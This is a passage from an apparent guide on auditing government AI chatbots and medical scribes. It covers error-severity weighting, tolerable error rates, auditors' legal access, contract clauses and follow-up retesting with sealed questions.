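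The hospital's own checks matter more now that Britain's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, has clarified which scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, but it is one if it saves notes without review and orders tests by itself. The Royal College of Physicians points out in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that suppliers previously needed medical device registration to join the NHS list of scribes. Suppliers certify themselves for that list, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

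### Putting numbers on severity

Sorting errors into classes gives auditors several error rates for each system. To rank two systems, some auditors will want a single score, which requires a weight for each class. Other fields also weight harms. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, for example, describes a severity scale measured in "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", which presumably counts each injury as a fraction of a death.

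Suppose auditors check 100 notes from each of two scribes. Scribe A makes 30 minor errors, while Scribe B makes five minor errors and three critical ones. By raw count, B looks nearly four times as good.

If a minor error counts as 1 and a critical error as *w*, A scores 30 and B scores 5 + 3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* = 25/3, or about 8.3.

| Weight of a critical error | Scribe A | Scribe B | Worse score |
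|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 8 | A |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | A |
| 8 | 30 | 29 | A |
| 9 | 30 | 32 | B |
| 20 | 30 | 65 | B |
| 100 | 30 | 305 | B |

An auditor who knows these results can make either scribe score better by choosing a weight of 5 or 10, both of which sound reasonable. With four classes, there are more weights to choose and so more ways to adjust the result. Auditors should therefore fix the weights before anyone marks a note. They could ask a few clinicians how many misspelled employer names they would accept to avoid one missed allergy. Most would probably give a number in the hundreds, in which case B is clearly worse.

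They should then run a sensitivity check by recalculating the scores with other plausible weights. If the clinicians' answers range from 20 to 500, B scores worse at every weight in that range, and the auditors can say so. If the answers range from 5 to 15, the ranking depends on whose judgement the auditors use, and the report should give the break-even weight of 8.3 instead of ranking the systems.

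Even a sensible weight can make weak evidence look strong. At a weight of 100, B scores about ten times as badly as A, but that difference depends on just three critical errors. If the two scribes were equally prone to critical errors, all three would still come from the same scribe 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). If B had made only one critical error, the break-even weight would have been 25. Readers can see how much the scores depend on a few errors only if the report gives the raw counts for each class beside them.

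### A limit for each class

Weighted scores also let a system offset dangerous errors by making fewer minor ones, such as spelling mistakes. At a weight of 20, scribe B could offset a critical error by making 20 fewer minor errors, if it made that many to begin with. Ontario's procurement had a similar flaw, since vendors could make up for inaccurate notes with points on other criteria. Auditors can prevent this by setting a separate tolerable error rate for each class of error.

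The auditors can test all the limits with one random sample. For 299 notes and 95% confidence, they might use these:

| Class | Tolerable share of notes with such an error | Most notes that can have one |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1% | 0 |
| Serious | 5% | 8 |
| Moderate | 10% | 21 |
| Minor | No limit | Report the count |

The limits here are invented, and 1% is very lenient for critical errors. In a province with 100,000 notes a day, it would allow 1,000 drafts a day that could kill or permanently injure someone. A limit of 0.1% is easier to defend, but to verify it auditors would have to check nearly 3,000 notes and find no critical errors, so they would have to rely on scripted consultations to look for such errors.

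Good products can also fail under the strict limit. If a scribe makes critical errors in 0.2% of its notes, a fifth of the limit, a sample of 299 notes still has about a 45% chance of including at least one with a critical error. The auditors should report any critical error they find, whatever the limit. But a single error in the sample means only that they can't rule out a rate above 1%, not that the rate is above 1%.

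Ideally the department will have set its own limits before launch. If it hasn't, the auditors can report that and propose limits, with reasons, before they start marking.

### After the doctor has read the draft

An error in a draft harms nobody if the doctor corrects it. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the regulator, NHS England reminds hospital leaders that users remain responsible for checking what a scribe writes. It also asks boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

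Doctors will catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose 100 drafts contain 40 obvious errors, such as the wrong sex, and 10 plausible ones, such as normal findings from an examination that never took place. If doctors catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones, four obvious and seven plausible errors remain. The total has fallen by 78%, from 50 to 11, but plausible errors have gone from a fifth of the total to nearly two thirds. A hospital that reported only the fall in the total would exaggerate how much safer the notes had become.

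Auditors should therefore publish the counts by class for both drafts and signed notes. If they put an error in a lower class because the doctor would probably notice it, they shouldn't also reduce the number of such errors by the share that doctors catch, because that counts the doctor's review twice. In a signed note, the doctor has already missed the error, so its class should reflect whether the next reader, perhaps a pharmacist, would notice it.

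### Potential and actual harm

All these classes describe potential harm. Two scribes may leave out the same allergy, and one patient may avoid harm because she mentions it to the pharmacist. If markers graded by outcome, they would put identical errors in different classes because of luck. They should grade errors by the harm they could reasonably have caused and report actual harm separately.

Actual harm is much harder to find. According to VA OIG, the veterans' health system's patient safety centre now plans to add the missing AI category to its incident reports and teach staff to recognise when AI played a part in an incident. This should reveal some cases but not how often they occur, because staff can report only the errors they notice.

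Auditors can instead start from the errors they have found. If they find 20 critical errors in signed notes, clinicians can check each patient's record for a wrong prescription or a missed test. For a chatbot, the department can check whether and when the user later applied, if it knows who they were. Even if none of the 20 patients came to harm, up to 14% of such errors could still cause harm, at the usual 95% confidence level. The report should then say that the errors could have injured patients but that the auditors found no case where they did.

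Auditors who find an allergy missing from a live record can't wait until publication to report it. They should agree with the clinic beforehand whom to tell and how quickly, and make the same arrangement with a benefits department for errors affecting claimants who still have time to apply.

### Compared with what

Doctors and call centre staff make errors too, so officials will ask whether the software is worse. The answer depends heavily on what people would have used otherwise.

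Asgari and colleagues compare their software's major errors with human errors of any severity. They write that they reduced major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-taking, but those rates, one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study that did not assess harm. When minor omissions are counted too, the software's two best versions left out 3.4 and 2.2 sentences per note, a much smaller advantage than their 0.4 and zero major omissions suggest. When the researchers had clinicians write notes from transcripts, those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the software's but fewer omissions. Auditors should have the same markers grade human and software notes on the same scale, without knowing which are which.

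Auditors may need to compare a chatbot's errors with those from a mix of alternatives. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a deadline and 40 get the wrong date. Without the chatbot, 300 of the 1,000 would have phoned, 600 would have read the official page and 100 would have relied on what they already believed.

| What people would have done | People | Share with the wrong date | People with the wrong date |
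|---|---|---|---|
| Phoned | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Read the official page | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Asked nobody | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Total without the chatbot | 1,000 | 3.1% | 31 |
| Used the chatbot | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

The department could truthfully say that the chatbot is more accurate than the phone line (4% wrong against 5%). But nine more people have the wrong date than if the chatbot didn't exist, because most of its users would otherwise have read a page that was nearly always right. In a country where few people can get through on the phone or understand the page, the chatbot could easily reduce the number of people with the wrong date. Auditors can find out which is the case by asking a sample of users what they would have done without it.

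One objection to such comparisons is that auditors could excuse a poor system because the human service is also poor. Canada's auditors found that phone staff correctly answered only 17% of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes. A chatbot that was right a third of the time would be nearly twice as accurate but would still mislead or fail most of its users. Citizens are entitled to correct information from a government chatbot even if the government's phone service is poor.

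The objection is right that auditors should judge the chatbot against the law and the tolerable rate for each class of error. They should report the phone line's errors as a separate finding. But the comparison with the phone line matters a lot when they decide what to recommend. If the chatbot exceeds the limit for critical errors but the phone line is worse, shutting down the chatbot would send people to a service that harms more of them. The auditors could instead recommend that the chatbot answer every question about deadlines with an approved sentence while the department repairs both services.

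Auditors should also compare the chatbot with the phone line separately for each class of claimant. Different phone agents make different mistakes, so a claimant who calls twice may hear the right answer. A chatbot may give the same wrong answer to nearly everyone who has been in hospital, and its average error rate across all users can hide this even when that rate is lower than the phone line's.

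## Access to evidence, and what happens after the report

Auditors can question a public chatbot without anyone's permission. They rely on the department or its supplier for almost everything else, including conversation logs, draft notes, test files and the dates of model changes. What they can demand depends on the law governing each audit office and the contracts that departments sign.

### What Ontario's auditors can demand

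The Government of Ontario's *Auditor General Act* (1990) requires ministries, government agencies, government-controlled corporations and bodies that receive provincial grants to provide the information that the auditor general believes she needs. It also gives her free access to their records, including electronic ones, and to property "belonging to or used by" them. The words "used by" matter for rented software, such as a hospital's AI scribe. Auditors could reasonably argue that they may run test recordings through the hospital's account. They have a weaker claim to the supplier's internal test results, which the hospital may never have seen.

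The auditor general can question anyone under oath about matters relevant to an audit. In principle this includes a supplier's engineers, though the power would be hard to enforce against an engineer in another country. She can station staff inside a ministry and, with approval from an all-party committee of the legislature, hire outside experts.

The Act also requires her to report programmes whose effectiveness could be measured but that have no satisfactory procedures for measuring it. A ministry that has never measured its chatbot's accuracy fits this description.

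The auditor general can't carry out a special audit of a municipality. She can only examine its accounting records for a provincial grant, so she could check what a city spent on a grant-funded chatbot but probably couldn't demand the conversations. The Act makes it an offence to destroy relevant records only in special audits and grant examinations, not in ordinary audits of ministries. The maximum fine for a company is $25,000, a trivial amount for a large software supplier. Auditors also can't collect personal information if other information would serve the purpose, so they should normally ask for conversations with the names removed.

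Auditors may also be unable to obtain privileged information, such as a lawyer's confidential advice. In *Auditor General v Laurentian* (2022), a university that received provincial grants had refused to hand over such material. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice found the Act too unclear to require disclosure, and the appeal court agreed, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Historical Access to Auditee Information Restricted Due to Court Ruling* (2023). The Act's access section still has its 2004 wording.

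A department could withhold privileged legal advice about its liability for a chatbot's wrong answers. It couldn't make an existing test file privileged by sending a copy to its lawyers, but it might claim privilege over a test they commissioned for a lawsuit. Auditors should ask early who ordered each test and why.

### Access in other countries

Canada's federal Auditor General Act, Britain's National Audit Act 1983 and the Dutch Government Accounts Act 2016 give national audit offices access to government records. In the United States, GAO gets its powers from title 31 of the United States Code, and inspectors general get theirs from the Inspector General Act of 1978.

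| Audit office | Inside government | Outside government | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Records and property that the body owns or uses | Questioning on oath | Report to the legislature; fines in some audits |
| Canada | Information related to the auditor general's duties, and explanations from federal staff | Questioning on oath | Report to Parliament |
| GAO | Agency records | Subpoena for records that a law or agreement already entitles it to see | Formal demand, report to Congress, then a lawsuit |
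| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Subpoena for documents | Report to the agency head and Congress; courts can enforce subpoenas |
| UK National Audit Office | Documents in the department's custody or control | Mainly documents that the department controls | Report to Parliament |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Ministries' records and information | Some bodies that receive public money or have legal duties | Report to parliament |

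Under the British wording, auditors' access to a log can depend on the department's contract with its supplier. Suppose the supplier stores a chatbot's conversations on its own servers. If the contract gives the department ownership of the conversations and the right to demand them at any time, the department probably controls them and the auditors can have them. Without such a clause, the department may truthfully say it has nothing to hand over.

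Reporting that a department withheld evidence doesn't give auditors the evidence. In 1989, Canada's Supreme Court declined to help the federal auditor general obtain cabinet papers about the purchase of an oil company, because the law's remedy for a refusal was a complaint to Parliament. Such a complaint would embarrass a department that hid its chatbot's test results, but the auditors still wouldn't have the results.

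GAO can sue an agency for records only after giving it 20 days to answer a formal demand and waiting another 20 days after reporting the refusal. The IRS keeps its call recordings for only 60 days, so a recording already three weeks old when GAO made its demand would be gone before GAO could sue. This is another reason to ask on the first day of an audit for records to be preserved.

### Clauses to put in the contract

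A department can avoid many of these disputes by settling access before it signs.

| Clause | What it should say | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | Auditors can question the current version, with the same settings the public gets, and may automate their questions | The supplier's terms of use may forbid automated testing |
| Logs | The department owns the conversations, can export them and can stop their deletion | The supplier decides what auditors see |
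| Version notice | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model and keeps the old one available for two weeks after the change | Auditors can't put the same questions to both versions |
| Test evidence | The supplier hands over its test questions, replies and marks | The department has only a percentage |
| Audit rights | The department's rights extend to its audit office and apply to subcontractors | The company that supplies the model can refuse |
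| Publication | Auditors may publish results and name the product | Readers learn that some products are bad but not which |

The notice and overlap periods are suggestions. The subcontractor clause is easy to forget, because the company that sells a scribe often rents the language model from another company. The publication clause would have helped the researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose contracts prevented them from reporting results for individual scribes.

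A small clinic has little chance of negotiating any of this with a large supplier, but a central buyer has a better chance. Supply Ontario says all its scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how well a company's security controls worked over a period. This will help protect patients' data, but it doesn't test for errors such as recording the wrong drug. The agency could use a similar clause to require annual accuracy results on new recordings.

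### What Ontario's agency accepted and refused

None of the offices in the comparison can normally order a department to repair or switch off a chatbot. They make recommendations, and the department can refuse.

The Auditor General of Ontario made five recommendations to Supply Ontario. The agency agreed with four and part of the fifth, but it committed to less in its replies than this suggests.

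| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply | What to check at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight | Refused | Accuracy scores of any vendors approved since |
| Set minimum scores for the same criteria | Agreed, to emphasise security and privacy | Whether accuracy has its own minimum |
| Have scribes make doctors confirm that they reviewed each note | Agreed to study whether future purchases can require it | Whether doctors' corrections catch more errors |
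| Obtain outside security reports every year | Agreed, and already in the contracts | Whether every vendor has supplied one |
| Require evidence of bias testing | Agreed to ask vendors for results in future | Whether the tests included a range of accents |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed to "consider" them | Whether evaluators watched any |

The auditors wanted minimum scores for accuracy and bias as well as for security and privacy, but the agency mentioned only security and privacy in its reply. It could set minimums for those two, describe the recommendation as implemented and still approve a scribe that scored zero for accuracy.

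The auditors also left a gap in their five recommendations by not asking Supply Ontario to retest the 20 scribes that doctors can already buy. Their recommendations on scoring, bias and live demonstrations apply to future procurements. The office plans a follow-up report after two years, around May 2028. The approved list runs until at least April 2028, so the follow-up may come just as the list's first term ends.

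The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario also checks on its recommendations after a longer interval. According to its *Operations Report* (2025), it followed up 14 reports from 2023 and tracked 656 actions it had recommended in 2020. This is a good way to find promises a department has forgotten, but few of today's AI scribes will still be running the same model in five years.

Ontario's technology ministry said it had blocked high-risk AI websites after the auditors finished their fieldwork. The auditors included this claim in their report but stated that they had not verified it and would do so at follow-up. Auditors could usefully follow this practice when a department says it has fixed its chatbot.

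### Publishing a warning before the audit is finished

On 15 January 2026, three months into their review, inspectors at the VA Office of Inspector General published a short memorandum warning that VA had no formal process for handling safety problems with its AI chat tools. According to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, they wanted the health system's leaders to know about the risk while the review continued. The memorandum made no recommendations.

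The final report followed almost five months later. By then, VA had put a representative of its patient safety centre on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The centre had also supplied safety information for the launch materials of new AI products, and VA had approached the Defense Health Agency about adding an AI category to the incident reporting system they share. VA OIG credits the memorandum with prompting VA to approach the agency and communicate better with the centre. The memorandum deserves only part of the credit for the approach to the agency, because the centre had already asked for the category in 2025.

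These changes concern committees, training materials and forms, and nobody has shown that clinical notes became more accurate. VA's guidance on clinical use of the chat tools isn't due until April 2027, 15 months after the warning. VA has promised that the guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use.

An early warning works well for a missing control, which auditors can prove before they finish an audit, but less well for an error rate. If auditors had marked only 50 of 300 conversations and found three errors, they would estimate an error rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%. If the final figure were 3%, officials would use the change to discredit both numbers. Auditors can still report an error straight away if they can reproduce it, such as the wrong deadline for people who were in hospital.

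Ontario's auditor general could have published a warning too, since the Act allows a special report at any time on a matter that shouldn't wait. The AI audit was a special report, but it appeared in May 2026, six months after fieldwork ended. During those six months, Supply Ontario reopened its list to new vendors. Ontario's auditors talk to management throughout an audit, so the agency probably knew about the problems by then, but doctors choosing a scribe didn't know about them.

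### Questions from a parliamentary committee

In Canada, the federal auditor general's reports go automatically to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, which chooses the ones to examine. The committee's *PACP Committee Meeting* minutes record that Gérard Deltell, an opposition member, moved for an immediate study of the audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's call centres. The agency's commissioner, Bob Hamilton, appeared before the committee on 23 October 2025, two days after the audit was published.

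Hamilton accepted the findings and all the recommendations. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Deltell asked him who pays when a taxpayer relies on wrong information from the agency and then receives a penalty. Hamilton replied that there were processes but they were "not ideal". The same question applies to anyone who relies on the agency's chatbot, and an auditor could hardly have asked him as publicly.

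Ministers were more defensive. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, accepted the report in December but called its sample small. In February the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the auditor general got the same figures as the agency when she used the same method. Her auditors had re-marked the agency's evaluations and got roughly the same figures for accuracy on individual taxes, but not for completeness.

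Champagne also said that the Canada Revenue Agency had increased its phone staff from 1,500 to 2,750, and that the share of callers who got through had risen from 35% to more than 70%. The improvement plan began seven weeks before the audit report came out, so the published report did not start it. The figures also don't show whether agents gave correct answers. To address accuracy, the agency promised to review by September 2026 how it evaluates calls, so the auditors can now ask for the results.

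They have less to ask about the chatbot because the audit made no recommendation about it, as a committee member pointed out in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. A committee can press officials for a few hours, but a follow-up can only check a specific promise.

### When to call a recommendation implemented

GAO publishes the status of each recommendation online as open, partly addressed, implemented or closed without being implemented. Agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done. GAO's main measure of success is the share of recommendations implemented after four years. That is a sensible period for rebuilding a payment system, but it covers several generations of language models.

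The VA Office of Inspector General also publishes the status of its recommendations, and in June 2026 it listed all three from its AI review as open. Its reports give the amount of money at stake, which is $0 for the AI review and $160,403 for the recommendations on an education debt programme. An omitted allergy could kill a patient without adding to these totals, so legislators who rank recommendations by cost would miss that risk.

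The Canadian call centres show why a completed action isn't enough to close a recommendation. The tax agency agreed with everything in a 2017 audit and later installed a new phone system, recorded calls and changed its training. Its target at the time of the audit was to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. It later relaxed the target to 65% within 15 minutes, and in 2024–25 it answered 18% of calls within that time, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada.

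A department could do the same with a chatbot by adopting a testing policy and then lowering its accuracy target. Auditors should therefore close a recommendation about accuracy only after a new test that uses the same tolerable error rates as the first.

### Audit offices that can give orders

Some audit offices can do more than recommend. Since 2019, South Africa's auditor-general has been able to act on a "material irregularity". This means a breach of legislation, fraud, theft or a breach of fiduciary duty that has caused or is likely to cause a material financial loss, the loss or misuse of a material public resource, or substantial harm to a public institution or the general public. The auditors first notify the official in charge and assess the response. If the official doesn't act, the auditors can make recommendations with a deadline, and if the official ignores those, they can order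 remedial action. An official who fails to recover a financial loss as ordered may have to repay it personally.

A chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong deadline could cause substantial harm to the public, but the auditors would still have to show that someone had broken the law or a fiduciary duty. They might be able to show this if a department had skipped a legally required test, but probably not if it had tested the chatbot carefully and it still gave the wrong deadline.

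Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts can set a deadline for a public body to correct an illegal act, suspend the act if the body doesn't comply, and fine officials. For contracts, Congress first decides whether to suspend. If neither Congress nor the government acts within 90 days, the court can decide. It is unclear whether the South African or Brazilian office has used such powers on an AI system.

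A binding order from the audit office would have settled the dispute over weights in Ontario. But the power to issue such orders would make it harder for an office to stay out of a chatbot's design, and forcing a chatbot to close could send people to a worse phone line. Binding powers would probably be most useful for obtaining evidence. An office that could order a supplier to stop deleting logs and provide a test account would gain a lot without having to run the service.

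### Testing the new version

At follow-up, auditors should repeat the design of the first test on the version the public is then using. If they first asked 40 questions about hospital stays, they should ask 40 again, with the same mix of wording, and mark the answers by the same rules. They also need to update the reference answers, because benefit rates and deadlines may have changed.

The original questions will no longer be secret at the follow-up, because they are in the department's log and the auditors may have pointed them out when they asked for the matching records. Staff could correct those answers and leave similar ones wrong. At the start, the auditors should therefore write twice as many questions as they need, split them at random, ask one half and seal the other for the follow-up. With a random split, neither half should be systematically harder.

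In the small-team design described earlier, a reserve of 40 more situations would add 40 hours to the first audit. The follow-up would then take about 28 hours to put 240 questions to the chatbot and mark the replies, plus some time to update the reference answers.

Asking both halves of the question set at follow-up gives the auditors a further check. Suppose a chatbot got 14 of 100 questions wrong in the first test. A year later it gets only two of those questions wrong, but it gets 14 of the 100 sealed questions wrong. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The department has fixed the answers it knew about, but the service as a whole is probably no better.

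Auditors who retest a chatbot should repeat the whole set of questions, not only the ones it failed. Suppose the chatbot has a 50% chance of failing each of 20 questions and always answers the rest correctly. It will fail about ten in the first test. If the auditors repeat only those ten, it will pass about five even if nobody has changed anything, and the department could claim to have halved the errors. Repeating the whole set avoids this and also reveals new errors.

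Smaller improvements are hard to confirm. If the true error rate falls from 15% to 10%, auditors who ask 200 different questions each time will find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. They should publish the margin of error and not describe a small fall as proof that the recommendation worked.

Two years is too long to wait for most follow-up checks. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the auditors will return to find the fourth replacement in use. They could recommend that the department repeat the original questions within three months of the report and after every model change, and publish the results. The auditors would ask the sealed questions after six to 12 months and use the regular two-year follow-up to check whether the department was still testing. For a critical error, they should return within weeks.

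Auditors can follow up on earlier audits without doing a full audit each time. Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, recently used one document to review progress on six earlier audits about First Nations communities, because she didn't want to come back years later and repeat old recommendations. An audit office could retest six departments' chatbots and publish the results together.

### Publishing the questions without spoiling the test

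Readers can't judge a test if they can't see the questions, as with the six that Canada's auditors asked the chatbot Charlie. But if auditors publish every question, the supplier can adjust its chatbot to answer them, and a language model trained on public web pages may learn the answers.

Auditors can largely avoid the conflict by holding some questions in reserve. They should keep only these unused questions secret and publish every question they have asked, with the reply and the reference answer, because the department already has those questions in its logs. If publication leads staff to correct the answers to 40 questions, at least the claimants who ask about those rules will benefit.

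Ontario's law makes such a reserve easy to protect, because the auditors' working papers can't go before the legislature and are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The auditors could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. This would let them prove later that they didn't pick harder questions after seeing the first results.

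### When a regulator can do more

Data protection authorities can investigate some suppliers that auditors can't. Under European and British data protection law, they can demand information directly from a company that handles personal data for a department, and can order it to stop handling that data. The law also requires personal data to be accurate. The authority may therefore be able to act if an AI scribe puts the wrong drug in a patient's record, but usually not if a chatbot misstates a deadline, because the deadline is a fact about the law rather than about a person.

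Medical device regulators can have a dangerous product corrected or withdrawn, but only if it counts as a medical device. In Britain, an AI scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as one. The bodies that license doctors can't fix the scribe, but unlike audit offices, they can discipline a doctor who signs notes without reading them.

Laws specific to AI may eventually fill some of the gaps. Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, in force since January 2025, lets the government set technical standards for public bodies' AI, require them to manage its risks and prohibit some uses. The province could in principle use it to require accuracy tests before any public body buys an AI scribe. The auditors found that the ministry responsible had not yet identified any uses to ban. They compared this with the European Union's AI Act, which bans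 practices such as social scoring by governments. Those bans wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives people wrong information about benefits.

Auditors may not be free to hand their evidence to a regulator. In Ontario, they must keep what they learn secret unless disclosure is required for administering the Auditor General Act or for proceedings under that Act or the Criminal Code. They might therefore be unable to send the privacy commissioner a file of faulty notes. They can publish the general finding and advise public servants about problems they come across, so a ministry could alert the commissioner itself. Before opening any patient records, an audit office should settle with its lawyers what it may disclose and to whom.

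There may be no regulator with the power to act if the housing benefit chatbot gives a wrong deadline. A claimant who missed the correct deadline as a result could still appeal, or complain to an ombudsman, who can investigate individual cases.
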